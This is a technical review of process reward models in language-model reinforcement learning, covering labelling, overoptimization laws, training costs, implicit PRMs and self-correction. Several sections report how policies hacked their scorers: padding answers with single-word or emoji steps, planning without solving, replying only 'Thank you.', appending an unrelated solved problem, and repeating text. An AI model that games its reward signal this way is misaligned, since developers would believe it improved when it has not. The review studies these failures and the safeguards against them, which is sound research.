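All of these tests used fairly short solutions. Long chains of thought would probably make the labels worse, because a policy that has learned to check its work recovers from more of its mistakes. Its success rate after a wrong step may then be almost as high as after a correct one, so the label hardly distinguishes them. Binary search also becomes less reliable, because it relies on continuations succeeding before the first error and failing after it. In a chain with retries, the success rate can fall and rise several times.

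Monte Carlo estimation also needs a known answer for every question it labels. Luo and colleagues point out that this rules out open-ended tasks unless someone adapts the method. A PRM trained on the labels can later score solutions to questions without known answers, but its training data comes from questions where an answer checker could already mark solutions with one comparison per solution.

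## How does a model learn to exploit a process reward model during training?

Better labels make a PRM more accurate, but every PRM still makes mistakes, and training rewards the policy for finding them. DeepSeek wrote that using a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Other teams have published the kind of evidence that DeepSeek left out, mostly from policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When a fixed PRM was the only source of reward, the policy usually ended up exploiting it. Fairly simple safeguards delayed or prevented this, but the runs were far shorter than DeepSeek's.

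### Why training presses harder on a scorer than ranking does

Training moves the policy toward whatever the PRM scores highly, whereas ranking answers with the PRM leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the PRM gives an undeservedly high score to some odd text that appears in only one answer in a million. Best-of-8 ranking will almost never encounter it. In training, however, a rollout with a little of this text scores slightly better than the others, so the update makes it more common in later rollouts. As this repeats, the text can eventually fill every answer.

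Researchers measure how far a policy has moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, in units called nats. The divergence is zero when both policies assign the same probabilities to every text. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for the best of 8 answers and only 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Training can move the policy much further because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

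*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which DeepSeek cites for its claim about reward hacking, measured what happens as training changes the policy. Human judgements were too expensive, so the OpenAI team treated the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The team trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, to predict which of two answers the large one would prefer, and then optimised policies against these imitations. The policies' scores from the imitations kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose to a peak and then fell.

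If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true score well:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the scorer's flaws reduce that gain. Under the second formula, the true score falls back to its starting value when d is about 2.7 times what it was at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the scorer more.

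Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, but it also reached a higher true score at its peak, so the extra optimization is useful at first. If training continues past the peak, the true score falls, and a developer who watches only the scorer's ratings cannot tell. In mathematics, the developer can get a warning by testing the policy on questions with known answers.

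Gao and colleagues also separate two ways in which a scorer can mislead. One is random noise. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true gain is the scorer's gain multiplied by:

variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

When the true score and the noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it, so the fall in the true score must have another cause. The paper attributes most of the fall to text unlike anything in the scorer's training data. If PRMs behave in the same way, random errors in Monte Carlo labels mainly shrink the real gain, and the serious damage comes from kinds of steps that were absent from the PRM's training data.

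More training data extends the safe distance only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove, for a simplified model, that a policy's true gain cannot exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), increasing it further brings no benefit and risks exploitation. Training the scorer on ten times as many comparisons therefore raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true score.

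Both papers studied scorers that learn from preferences between whole answers, and neither tested a PRM. They support a weaker version of DeepSeek's claim, in which optimising against a fixed, imperfect scorer eventually stops helping. They also show a real gain before that point, which DeepSeek omits by saying "inevitably".

### Adding up the step scores

PRMs have a weakness that whole-answer scorers lack, which is that the policy controls how many scores it gets. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards:

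Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and language model developers often set it to 1. If most steps get a positive score, the policy can raise the sum of its step scores by writing more steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed how severe this exploitation can be. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths questions. The reward combined an answer checker with scores from a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. The full runs made five passes (epochs) through the training questions.

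| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Answer checker | 30.6% |
| Answer checker and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Answer checker and summed PRM scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Answer checker and normalised PRM scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Answer checker and bounded PRM scores | 31.4% |

In one example, the problem was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The policy wrote a few headings, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9. It then added a long series of steps, each containing a single word or an emoji, and received a total reward of 146. The PRM gave these junk steps low scores, about 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score adds to the total. In the study's main experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 5, so 42 junk steps at 0.12 each would earn more than a correct answer.

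The row for normalised scores uses the scheme from DeepSeek's 2024 paper on mathematics. Here it delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. DeepSeek may have had the same problem in its failed PRM trial, but it does not say how it combined the scores.

Gao and colleagues bounded the total reward in two ways. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and caps the result at zero, giving min(r − η, 0). Good steps get zero reward and bad ones get a negative reward, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises the total. Their Delta rule gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and leaves the last step to the answer checker. If the scores before the last step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score, however many steps follow.

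The two rules made the PRM safe to use in these runs, but it improved results only slightly. Using both rules gave the best result in the table, less than one point above the answer checker alone. Across six Qwen models, the combination beat the checker on nearly every measure, again usually by a little.

### Taking the minimum instead

*Stop Summation* also names the sum as the main cause of hacking. Its method, PURE, gives a step the lowest score that is still to come. If w is the step with the lowest score in the whole answer, then:

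Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for steps up to and including w

Gₜ = 0 for steps after w

To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE approximates this rule by multiplying each score by a weight and summing as usual. The weight for score rᵢ is exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T), with T set to 0.1, so the lowest score gets nearly all the weight.

Suppose an answer opens with three steps of planning and then goes wrong while calculating. The PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps, γ is 1, and the advantage calculation's usual subtraction of an average is left out:

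| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plan | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3. Plan | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. Correct calculation | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 5. Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 6. Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Rewarding the sum of the step scores makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, even where the calculation is correct. If the policy stopped after step 3, its total would rise from 1.9 to 2.6, and every further planning step would add to it. Using the minimum step score instead removes the reward for extra steps, but it doesn't reward finishing. The three planning steps alone would get 0.8, the same as a complete, correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.8.

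The paper describes three kinds of hacking, each with its own cause:

1. The policy planned but never solved the problem. Asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never put in a number. This came from summing the scores.
2. The policy put everything into one step. The program had subtracted the average step score of the other answers from every step, so answers with more steps lost more. The policy responded by no longer writing blank lines, which marked the step boundaries. Spreading the subtraction over tokens instead of steps fixed this.
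3. The policy wrote no solution at all, only "Thank you." or an empty reply. The PRM reads from left to right and scores a step without knowing whether anything follows, so it gave these replies high scores.

The PRM in these experiments ranked answers well. When it picked one of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. Training on the sum of its scores still collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average over five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 at the start. Adding rewards from an answer checker did not prevent the collapse.

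The minimum rule worked much better. On 500 MATH problems, it took about 30% as many training steps as an answer checker to reach the same accuracy. These are the averages over the five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Answer checker | PRM only, minimum rule | PRM, plus checked answers for 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
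| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The mixed reward used known answers for only about 800 of the 8,000 questions, so it could suit a developer with few checkable questions. But the mixed run's score of 53.3, the best in the table, depends heavily on one small competition test, on which it scored 82.5 and the other two runs scored 60.0. Without that test, its lead over the answer checker shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6. For the other two starting models, the lead without that test is still more than 3 points.

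The table also uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it does not show what happened later. With the PRM as the only reward, the policy began to hack it at around step 270, even under the minimum rule. The PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Every PRM-only experiment in the paper ended this way, usually with irrelevant or empty replies.

*Stop Summation* also calls this outcome inevitable, but for a narrower reason than DeepSeek's. It attributes the problem to the design of current PRMs, which score each step without reading the rest of the answer. A PRM that reads the whole answer first would not have this flaw, and a rule that withholds reward from any reply without a final answer would prevent the crudest cases.

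### Training on problems the policy cannot solve

Policies can also exploit a PRM when its step scores are not added together. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a PRM as the only reward. The reward for each answer was the last step's score when they used Skywork's 1.5B PRM, and the lowest step score when they used Qwen's 7B PRM.

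With Skywork's PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3–4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

The policy exploited the two PRMs in different ways. Under Qwen's PRM, which detects mistakes, it gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score was perfect. The minimum rule left the same gap in PURE. Under Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

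To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy answer problems from the 2025 AIME and then reworded its answers without changing the mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but that doesn't mean the reasoning improved, since accuracy had barely changed.

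A separate test suggests why such tricks work. When the team gave each PRM the solution without the question, the average score fell by just 0.07 for Qwen's PRM and 0.20 for Skywork's 7B PRM, so both seem to judge a solution largely by how it reads.

The training experiment is an extreme case because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy can solve almost no AIME problems. With so few correct rollouts, the PRM had little good reasoning to reinforce, and the policy's only easy way to raise its reward was to exploit the PRM. An answer checker would also have taught the policy very little, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, but the team did not run that comparison. The 7-billion-parameter policies in *Stop Summation* trained on easier problems and improved for hundreds of steps before they began to hack the PRM. The difficulty of the problems probably affects how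 soon hacking starts.

### A PRM that beat an answer checker

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report new exploits, but also the best evidence against the claim that models inevitably learn to exploit PRMs. Their 14-billion-parameter PRM checks each step in writing, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They used that verdict as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, after teaching it to tag its steps and final answer.

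At first the policy exploited the PRM by attempting the question and then adding an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution. The PRM scored the added solution as correct and gave full reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on the test problems dropped to near zero. Training with an outcome reward model, which gave only one score at the end, also collapsed, at about step 400. This exploit therefore affects learned scorers in general, whether or not they check individual reasoning steps.

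The team blocked the exploit with a format check that allowed reward only for answers with exactly one answer tag, one boxed result and nothing after the answer. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the policy then scored 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for the same model trained with an answer checker and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Training with a PRM that gave step verdicts without writing out its reasoning produced a score of 44.1%. The lead may come from a PRM's ability to withhold reward from a correct answer that rests on faulty steps, which an answer checker cannot do.

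In this successful version, every token in an answer gets the same credit. The result shows that a carefully guarded PRM can replace an answer checker, but it says little about the benefit of crediting steps separately. When Rahman and colleagues did use the step verdicts directly, two more exploits appeared:

- In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. One wrong step in 5 gives a share of 80%, and one in 20 gives 95%, so the policy split simple operations into many small steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on.
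- In another version, the program divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A single correct step then earned 1, while each of ten correct steps earned 0.1. The policy put its whole solution into one step.

A third version gave no credit to wrong steps in successful answers and no blame to correct steps in failed ones. It averaged 44.0% across three benchmarks, about 3 points more than the plain verdict, so step-level credit may help. But without a penalty for extra steps, this version also led the policy to write longer and longer solutions, and the PRM then missed most of the errors in them.

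All of these formulas seem reasonable, but each one favored solutions with a different number of steps. A developer who wants to use step scores has to work out what the formula rewards besides correct reasoning, and the policy is likely to learn to exploit anything the developer overlooks.

### Answer checkers have loopholes too

An answer checker can also reward a lucky guess that follows bad reasoning. *Kimi k1.5* reports that Moonshot removed most of the questions that were easy to hack this way by dropping those a model could guess within eight tries.

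Removing every question that a model guesses correctly within eight tries will still leave some guessable questions. If the model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer, all eight guesses fail 66% of the time and the question stays in the training data. With 16 rollouts per question, as DeepSeek used, there would then be a 56% chance that at least one is right by luck. GRPO strongly reinforces these rare successes, including any bad reasoning that came before the guess.

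*Stop Summation* describes a more dramatic failure in a run that combined the PRM with an answer checker and doubled the PRM's weight. Training went well until step 361, when some very long, repetitive answers ended in the right result and the checker marked them correct. By step 365 the rewards and the accuracy had collapsed. The team tried using a program to detect repeated text and treat those answers as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

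This collapse is not strong evidence against answer checkers, because the checker was not the only cause. The PRM supplied much of the reward and also failed to penalise the repetition. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for far longer on rule-based rewards alone, and its accuracy rose greatly.

Even a policy that exploits an answer checker on maths questions has to produce the right answers, so its accuracy on the training questions cannot fall to zero while the reward is high. The reply that only promised to solve the problem showed that this can happen with a PRM. An answer checker prevents it only if the checker has the correct answer. When Rahman and colleagues instead rewarded agreement among 16 answers, the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and training collapsed after 150 steps.

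### Is "inevitably" supported?

The evidence largely supports DeepSeek's claim when a fixed PRM supplies the whole reward. Policies exploited the PRM in all the PRM-only experiments in *Stop Summation*, in both AIME runs by Tiwari and colleagues, and in Rahman and colleagues' runs without format checks. These experiments used different PRMs and combined the scores in different ways, so one badly built model is unlikely to explain the pattern.

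"Inevitably" is too strong as a description of every use of PRMs in training. Policies trained stably and improved when developers bounded the total reward, checked answer format, or added known answers for a tenth of the questions. Developers can also retrain the PRM as the policy changes, or reduce the weight of its reward over time.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that PRMs "may suffer from severe reward hacking" because their scores are noisier, possibly due to a lack of step labels. Noise is only part of the explanation, because the policies in these experiments earned their rewards from padding, endless planning and empty replies. These behaviours exploit systematic errors in the scoring, which more labels of the usual kind would not necessarily fix.

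The successful runs were also short. PURE's lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and Rahman and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens. R1-Zero trained for more than ten times as many steps as PURE's shorter runs, with answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Several of the failed runs had seemed to be training normally for 270 to 400 steps, so a safeguard that works for 500 steps may fail before 10,000. DeepSeek could well have seen reward hacking that these safeguards would not have stopped.

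DeepSeek accepted some risk of hacking where it had no rule to apply. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used a learned scorer to reward helpfulness, though only late in training. It had rules for mathematics and programming, so a PRM would have needed a clear advantage there to justify even a moderate risk of hacking.

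## What does it cost to run and retrain a process reward model during training?

DeepSeek also objected to the cost of retraining a PRM. Retraining becomes necessary because the policy's writing changes during training, while the PRM learned from older text. Scoring the rollouts is fairly cheap, but labelling new ones step by step can cost more than the rest of training. Since DeepSeek's report, researchers have kept PRMs up to date without step labels, though only with much smaller models.

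### Why a PRM goes out of date

As training changes the policy, its answers look less like the ones the PRM was trained on, so the PRM's scores become less reliable. Researchers call this distribution shift.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives an idea of how far a policy can drift during training. DeepSeek found that words signaling reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent in R1-Zero's answers. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. A PRM trained on the early answers would have seen very few examples of the policy stopping to reconsider.

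Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, measured how drift affects a PRM's accuracy. While training a 7-billion-parameter policy, they checked how often each PRM scored a right answer above a wrong one. A PRM that they left unchanged started with high accuracy but gradually got worse, while two PRMs that they kept updating on the policy's new answers improved.

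Using a PRM and keeping it current adds four things to a training run:

- memory for another model
- a scoring pass over every rollout
- fresh step labels for some of the new rollouts
- a second training job, which can go wrong even when the first is running well.

### A rough estimate

By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 units of computation per parameter to generate a token and about 6 to train on it. The policy therefore needs about 8 per parameter for each token. A PRM of the same size needs about 2 more to score the token, which adds 25% to the computation.

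The estimates below also include retraining the PRM on 1% of the rollouts, assuming that a model as large as the policy writes eight continuations from every step to produce the labels.

| Extra work | Units per token and parameter | Increase over the policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every rollout | 2 | 25% |
| Training the PRM on 1% of rollouts | 0.06 | under 1% |
| Monte Carlo labels for that 1%, at 10 steps each | 0.8 | 10% |
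| Monte Carlo labels for that 1%, at 200 steps each | 16 | 200% |

A 1% sample is fairly small. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so 1% is about 53,000, fewer than the 75,000 solutions used to train OpenAI's 2023 PRM. For long chains of thought, producing the labels takes far more compute than running or training the PRM. A binary search for the first error would cut the figure in the last row to about 8%, but that method is unreliable when a chain contains retries.

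The compute a PRM adds also depends on its size. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A 7-billion-parameter PRM would therefore add only about 5%, while Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which uses all its parameters for each token, would add nearly 50%. A small PRM may not be good enough, however, since Qwen's did slightly worse than a majority vote at choosing among a 72-billion-parameter policy's answers.

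*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. That is about 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. If GPU time rose in proportion to computation, scoring with an equally large PRM would have added about $50,000, and labelling 1% of the rollouts at 200 steps each would have added about $400,000. In practice, scoring would probably add less than 25% to the training time, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to generate them one at a time.

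The compute needed for scoring is therefore a weak reason on its own to avoid a PRM. DeepSeek could also run a large reward model. Its helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1, plus a part that outputs a score, although DeepSeek used it only late in training. The objection to using a PRM is much stronger when it includes relabelling, or when the PRM brings little benefit, as DeepSeek says it found.

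### DeepSeek's earlier practice

A year before R1, DeepSeek had retrained a reward model during reinforcement learning and reported good results. Its 2024 paper on mathematics describes a procedure that runs in rounds:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a number of steps.
2. Build new training data for the reward model from the policy's latest answers.
3. Continue training the reward model on this data, mixed with 10% of older data so that it does not forget what it learned before.
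4. Start the next round with the updated reward model.

DeepSeek ran two rounds of reward model retraining with a 7-billion-parameter policy and reported a significant improvement on GSM8K and MATH, mostly in the first round. Each round also reset the reference model, a fixed copy of the policy that GRPO uses to limit how far the policy moves, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the retrained reward model.

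Rewarding each step had also worked better than giving one reward per answer in the paper's small comparison. In the main run, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. DeepSeek built the reward model's training data with Math-Shepherd's method, so it had experience with automatic step labels. It also listed high-quality PRMs as an important direction for future work.

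DeepSeek's only explanation for changing course is a short list of objections in *DeepSeek-R1*, but the scale of the new project is a likely reason. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Retraining a PRM on the same schedule would have required about 25 rounds of fresh labels instead of two, and the answers to be labeled would have been much longer.

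The 2024 experiments also didn't test GRPO with an answer checker, the combination DeepSeek eventually chose. They compared GRPO using a reward model with a simpler method using an answer checker, and GRPO did better. But the simpler method reinforced right answers without penalising wrong ones, so the comparison was a poor test of the answer checker. R1-Zero later showed how well GRPO could work with one.

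### A PRM trained on final answers

The main reply to the cost objection is the implicit PRM, which learns from right and wrong final answers but can score every token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. They train one as the scorer and leave the other, the reference model, unchanged. If P is the probability that the scorer gives to some text, and P_ref is the reference model's probability for the same text, the score of an answer is:

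score(answer) = β × log(P(answer) ÷ P_ref(answer))

The constant β sets the scale of the score. Training raises the score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, as with an outcome reward model.

Token rewards follow from how language models work. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The score is therefore the sum of one term per token:

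rₜ = β × log(P(token t, given the text before it) ÷ P_ref(token t, given the text before it))

With β at 0.05, a token gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, if the scorer gives it a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3. If the scorer gives it 0.1 instead, the reward is about −0.055.

It isn't obvious that these terms should say anything useful about unfinished reasoning, because training only ever used complete answers. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total is a kind of forecast:

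r₁ + … + rₜ = β × log(average of exp(score ÷ β) over continuations)

The average covers every way the reference model could finish the answer, weighted by P_ref, the probability that model gives each ending. For the part still to come, the average of P ÷ P_ref is the sum of P over all possible endings, which is 1. The average for the whole answer therefore equals the ratio for the text so far.

A token's reward is the change in this forecast, so an implicit PRM is closer to a value model than to a judge of whether a step is correct. The forecast is more optimistic when β is smaller. A very large β gives the average score of the continuations, like a soft label, and a very small one gives the best score among them, like a hard label. Suppose half the continuations from a step would score 1 and half would score 0. With β at 1, the forecast is 0.62. With β at 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues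 used, it is 0.97, close to the hard label of 1.

The theorem guarantees only that the running total correctly predicts the scorer's own final score, and that score can be wrong. If the scorer gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, the token rewards will be higher for that style too.

The method still saves a lot of computation. Yuan and colleagues calculate that collecting step labels with Math-Shepherd's method takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. Their PRM, trained on eight answers to each of 33,000 questions, was better at choosing answers than their own version of Math-Shepherd's. Adding step labels didn't improve it further. Scoring an answer takes about twice as much computation as with an ordinary PRM because the reference model has to read the answer too, although leaving out the reference model did little or no harm in some tests.

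### Updating the PRM with PRIME

Cui and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, use an implicit PRM in a training method called PRIME. The policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as the same model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each step then goes like this:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions.
2. An answer checker marks them, and the program drops questions that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
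3. The PRM and the reference model read the remaining answers, which gives a reward for every token.
4. The program trains the PRM on these answers, using the checker's marks as labels.
5. It adds an advantage based on the token rewards to one based on the checker's marks, and updates the policy.

PRIME trains the PRM on fresh answers and marks that the policy's training already requires, so it needs no extra labelling. It rewards individual tokens, so answers do not have to be divided into steps. But it still depends on an answer checker, so it cannot train on questions without known answers.

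The team timed training steps on eight A800 GPUs:

| Seconds per training step | Rollouts | Policy update | PRM update | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 282.4 | 157.9 | 0 | 90.4 | 530.7 |
| PRIME | 281.7 | 156.6 | 150.9 | 91.1 | 680.3 |

Cui and colleagues report that training time rose by 24%, but the totals in their table give 28%. By the rule of thumb, scoring every rollout with an equally large PRM and training the PRM on it would double the computation. Training time rose much less than that because generating the rollouts was the slowest part. When the team trained a model that writes longer answers, the overhead fell to about 18%.

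A smaller PRM could further reduce the compute needed. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% when trained with PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so PRM size made little difference.

PRIME also trained much faster than VinePPO, which estimates the advantage by sampling continuations (Monte Carlo estimation) instead of training a PRM. In the PRIME team's comparison on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 96 steps took 1.22 hours with PRIME and 13.94 hours with VinePPO, and PRIME's accuracy was slightly higher.

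In these experiments, PRIME's gains outweighed its overhead. It needed 40% as many steps as training with the answer checker alone to reach the same training reward. Its steps were slower, so the time saved was about half. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% over seven maths and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the checker alone. It still led by 3.7 points when the team extended training to 800 steps.

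The size of the benefit is uncertain. PRIME's benchmark average was only 36.5% at step 160, so much of its lead at step 240 came from a late jump. The gain was smaller with DeepSeek's GRPO, where PRIME raised the average from 36.1% to 37.8%. The largest policy had 32 billion parameters, and when the team skipped the initial fine-tuning on worked solutions, progress levelled off after about 50 steps.

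There is even less evidence on long reasoning. Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 for 330 steps, and its average over five maths benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 52.0%. They compared it with DeepScaleR, which had trained the same model without a PRM. PRIME reached a similar training reward in about a third as many steps, but they had to estimate DeepScaleR's curve from a published figure. On the 2024 AIME, PRIME's model scored 32.1%, and DeepScaleR's scored 33.9% after 1,040 steps.

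### Implicit PRMs are poor at finding errors

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team tested two implicit PRMs from the PRIME project, called EurusPRM. The two models scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's own PRM of the same size. On OlympiadBench, they rejected most of the sound solutions, accepting only 19.8% and 18.0%.

This is strong evidence that learning from final answers does not by itself produce a good step checker. It is weaker evidence against PRIME, because the main PRIME run used a different PRM, which started from scratch and learned only from the policy's own answers. When Cui and colleagues instead started PRIME with a EurusPRM, trained in advance on 500,000 answers from other models, the policy did worse, even when they kept updating the PRM. They suspect the other models' answers were too unlike the policy's.

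ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, while an implicit PRM is trained to predict success. This difference does not fully explain the EurusPRMs' result on ProcessBench, because they were also poor at picking answers. Their best-of-8 averages were 61.6% and 62.0%, below the 66.2% of a majority vote.

A PRM that is poor at finding errors may still speed up training. Cui and colleagues cite the theory of reward shaping, under which rewards based on changes in a forecast can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. PRIME's PRM also only has to compare the current policy's answers, and the checker still rewards the correct ones. But if this explains the gain, PRIME offers little protection against correct answers with faulty derivations, because the checker marks such answers correct and the PRM is trained on those marks.

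### Training a verifier that writes out its checks

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a method for training the policy together with a generative PRM, called a verifier. The verifier comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward when that verdict matches the answer checker's, plus a smaller one for following the required format. Nobody labels the steps, but the hope is that the verifier has to learn to judge them to get the verdict right.

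Training alternates between three steps for the policy and one for the verifier. The policy's reward combines the checker's mark with the verifier's marks for each reasoning step, divided by the number of those steps.

The second training job went wrong at first. Most of the policy's early solutions were incorrect, so the verifier quickly learned to earn a good reward by rejecting everything. The team fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution in the verifier's training. They also trained the verifier for 40 steps before letting it influence the policy.

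After 200 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. It matched ordinary GRPO's final accuracy on 500 MATH problems after 60 steps, which the paper presents as a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. That count leaves out the verifier's 40 preparatory training steps and about 20 more along the way, which bring the total to about 120. The verifier also has to write a check of every rollout, which takes much longer than reading it once, so the real saving is smaller and could disappear.

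A small experiment tested whether updating the verifier mattered. The task was to join the last letters of several words, so a program could label every step. When the team froze the verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and ended up performing worse than with ordinary GRPO. Training both models together gave the best result. But the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment is better evidence that a bad verifier hurts training than that an outdated one does.

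*RL Tango* reports that its main verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench and calls this the best score among models of its size. Its comparison omits Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which had scored 73.5 four months earlier. Still, 43.9 is well above the 35.1 the paper lists for a EurusPRM, and the verifier needed no step labels either.

The paper argues that written, randomly sampled verdicts are harder to exploit than the fixed scores in PRIME. The experiments hardly test this, because the GRPO run reduced the weight of the step rewards from 0.1 toward 0.001 as a precaution against hacking. By the end, the policy was learning almost entirely from the answer checker.

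Other methods try to avoid step labels. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes FreePRM, which estimates step labels from whether the final answer is correct, and Self-PRM, which uses a policy's own ability, after reinforcement learning, to judge its reasoning. If that ability is good enough, a developer would not need to keep a separate PRM up to date.

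## Does penalising wrong steps discourage self-correction?

A reasoning model has to notice its mistakes and recover from them, which it can only practise if it sometimes makes them. Moonshot worried that judging each step separately could train this ability away. Moonshot made this argument about value functions, where it is weak. The argument is stronger against PRMs that mark errors, although Moonshot didn't apply it to them.

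### Moonshot's argument

*Kimi k1.5* describes a model that is partway through a chain of thought and has two possible next steps. One leads directly to the correct answer, and the other contains an error. A perfect value function would give the flawed step a lower value, so training would make that step less likely. Moonshot sees this as a drawback, because a model that takes the flawed step and still reaches the right answer has practised trial and error. A reward based only on the final answer would give that whole attempt full credit, including the flawed step. Moonshot writes that it cared more about teaching good problem-solving strategies than about high accuracy on the training problems.

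Moonshot did not test this, and two other parts of its training also affected self-correction. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the policy on a small set of long solutions that included reflection and alternative approaches, so the policy did not have to discover these habits by itself. Its length reward, however, discouraged self-correction, because a correct answer with a detour is usually longer than one without and so receives a lower reward.

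### A numerical test

Suppose the two steps are equally likely, and the policy goes on to succeed 90% of the time after the sound step and 40% of the time after the flawed one. The expected reward before the choice is 0.65. With an outcome reward, a rollout containing the flawed step has an advantage of 0.35 if it recovers and −0.65 if it fails. The average is:

0.4 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.65 = −0.25

An exact value function also gives the flawed step −0.25 (0.40 − 0.65), so both methods discourage it equally on average. Moonshot's argument covers only the rollouts that recover, in which an outcome reward does reinforce the error. It leaves out the rollouts that fail, which are more common in this example.

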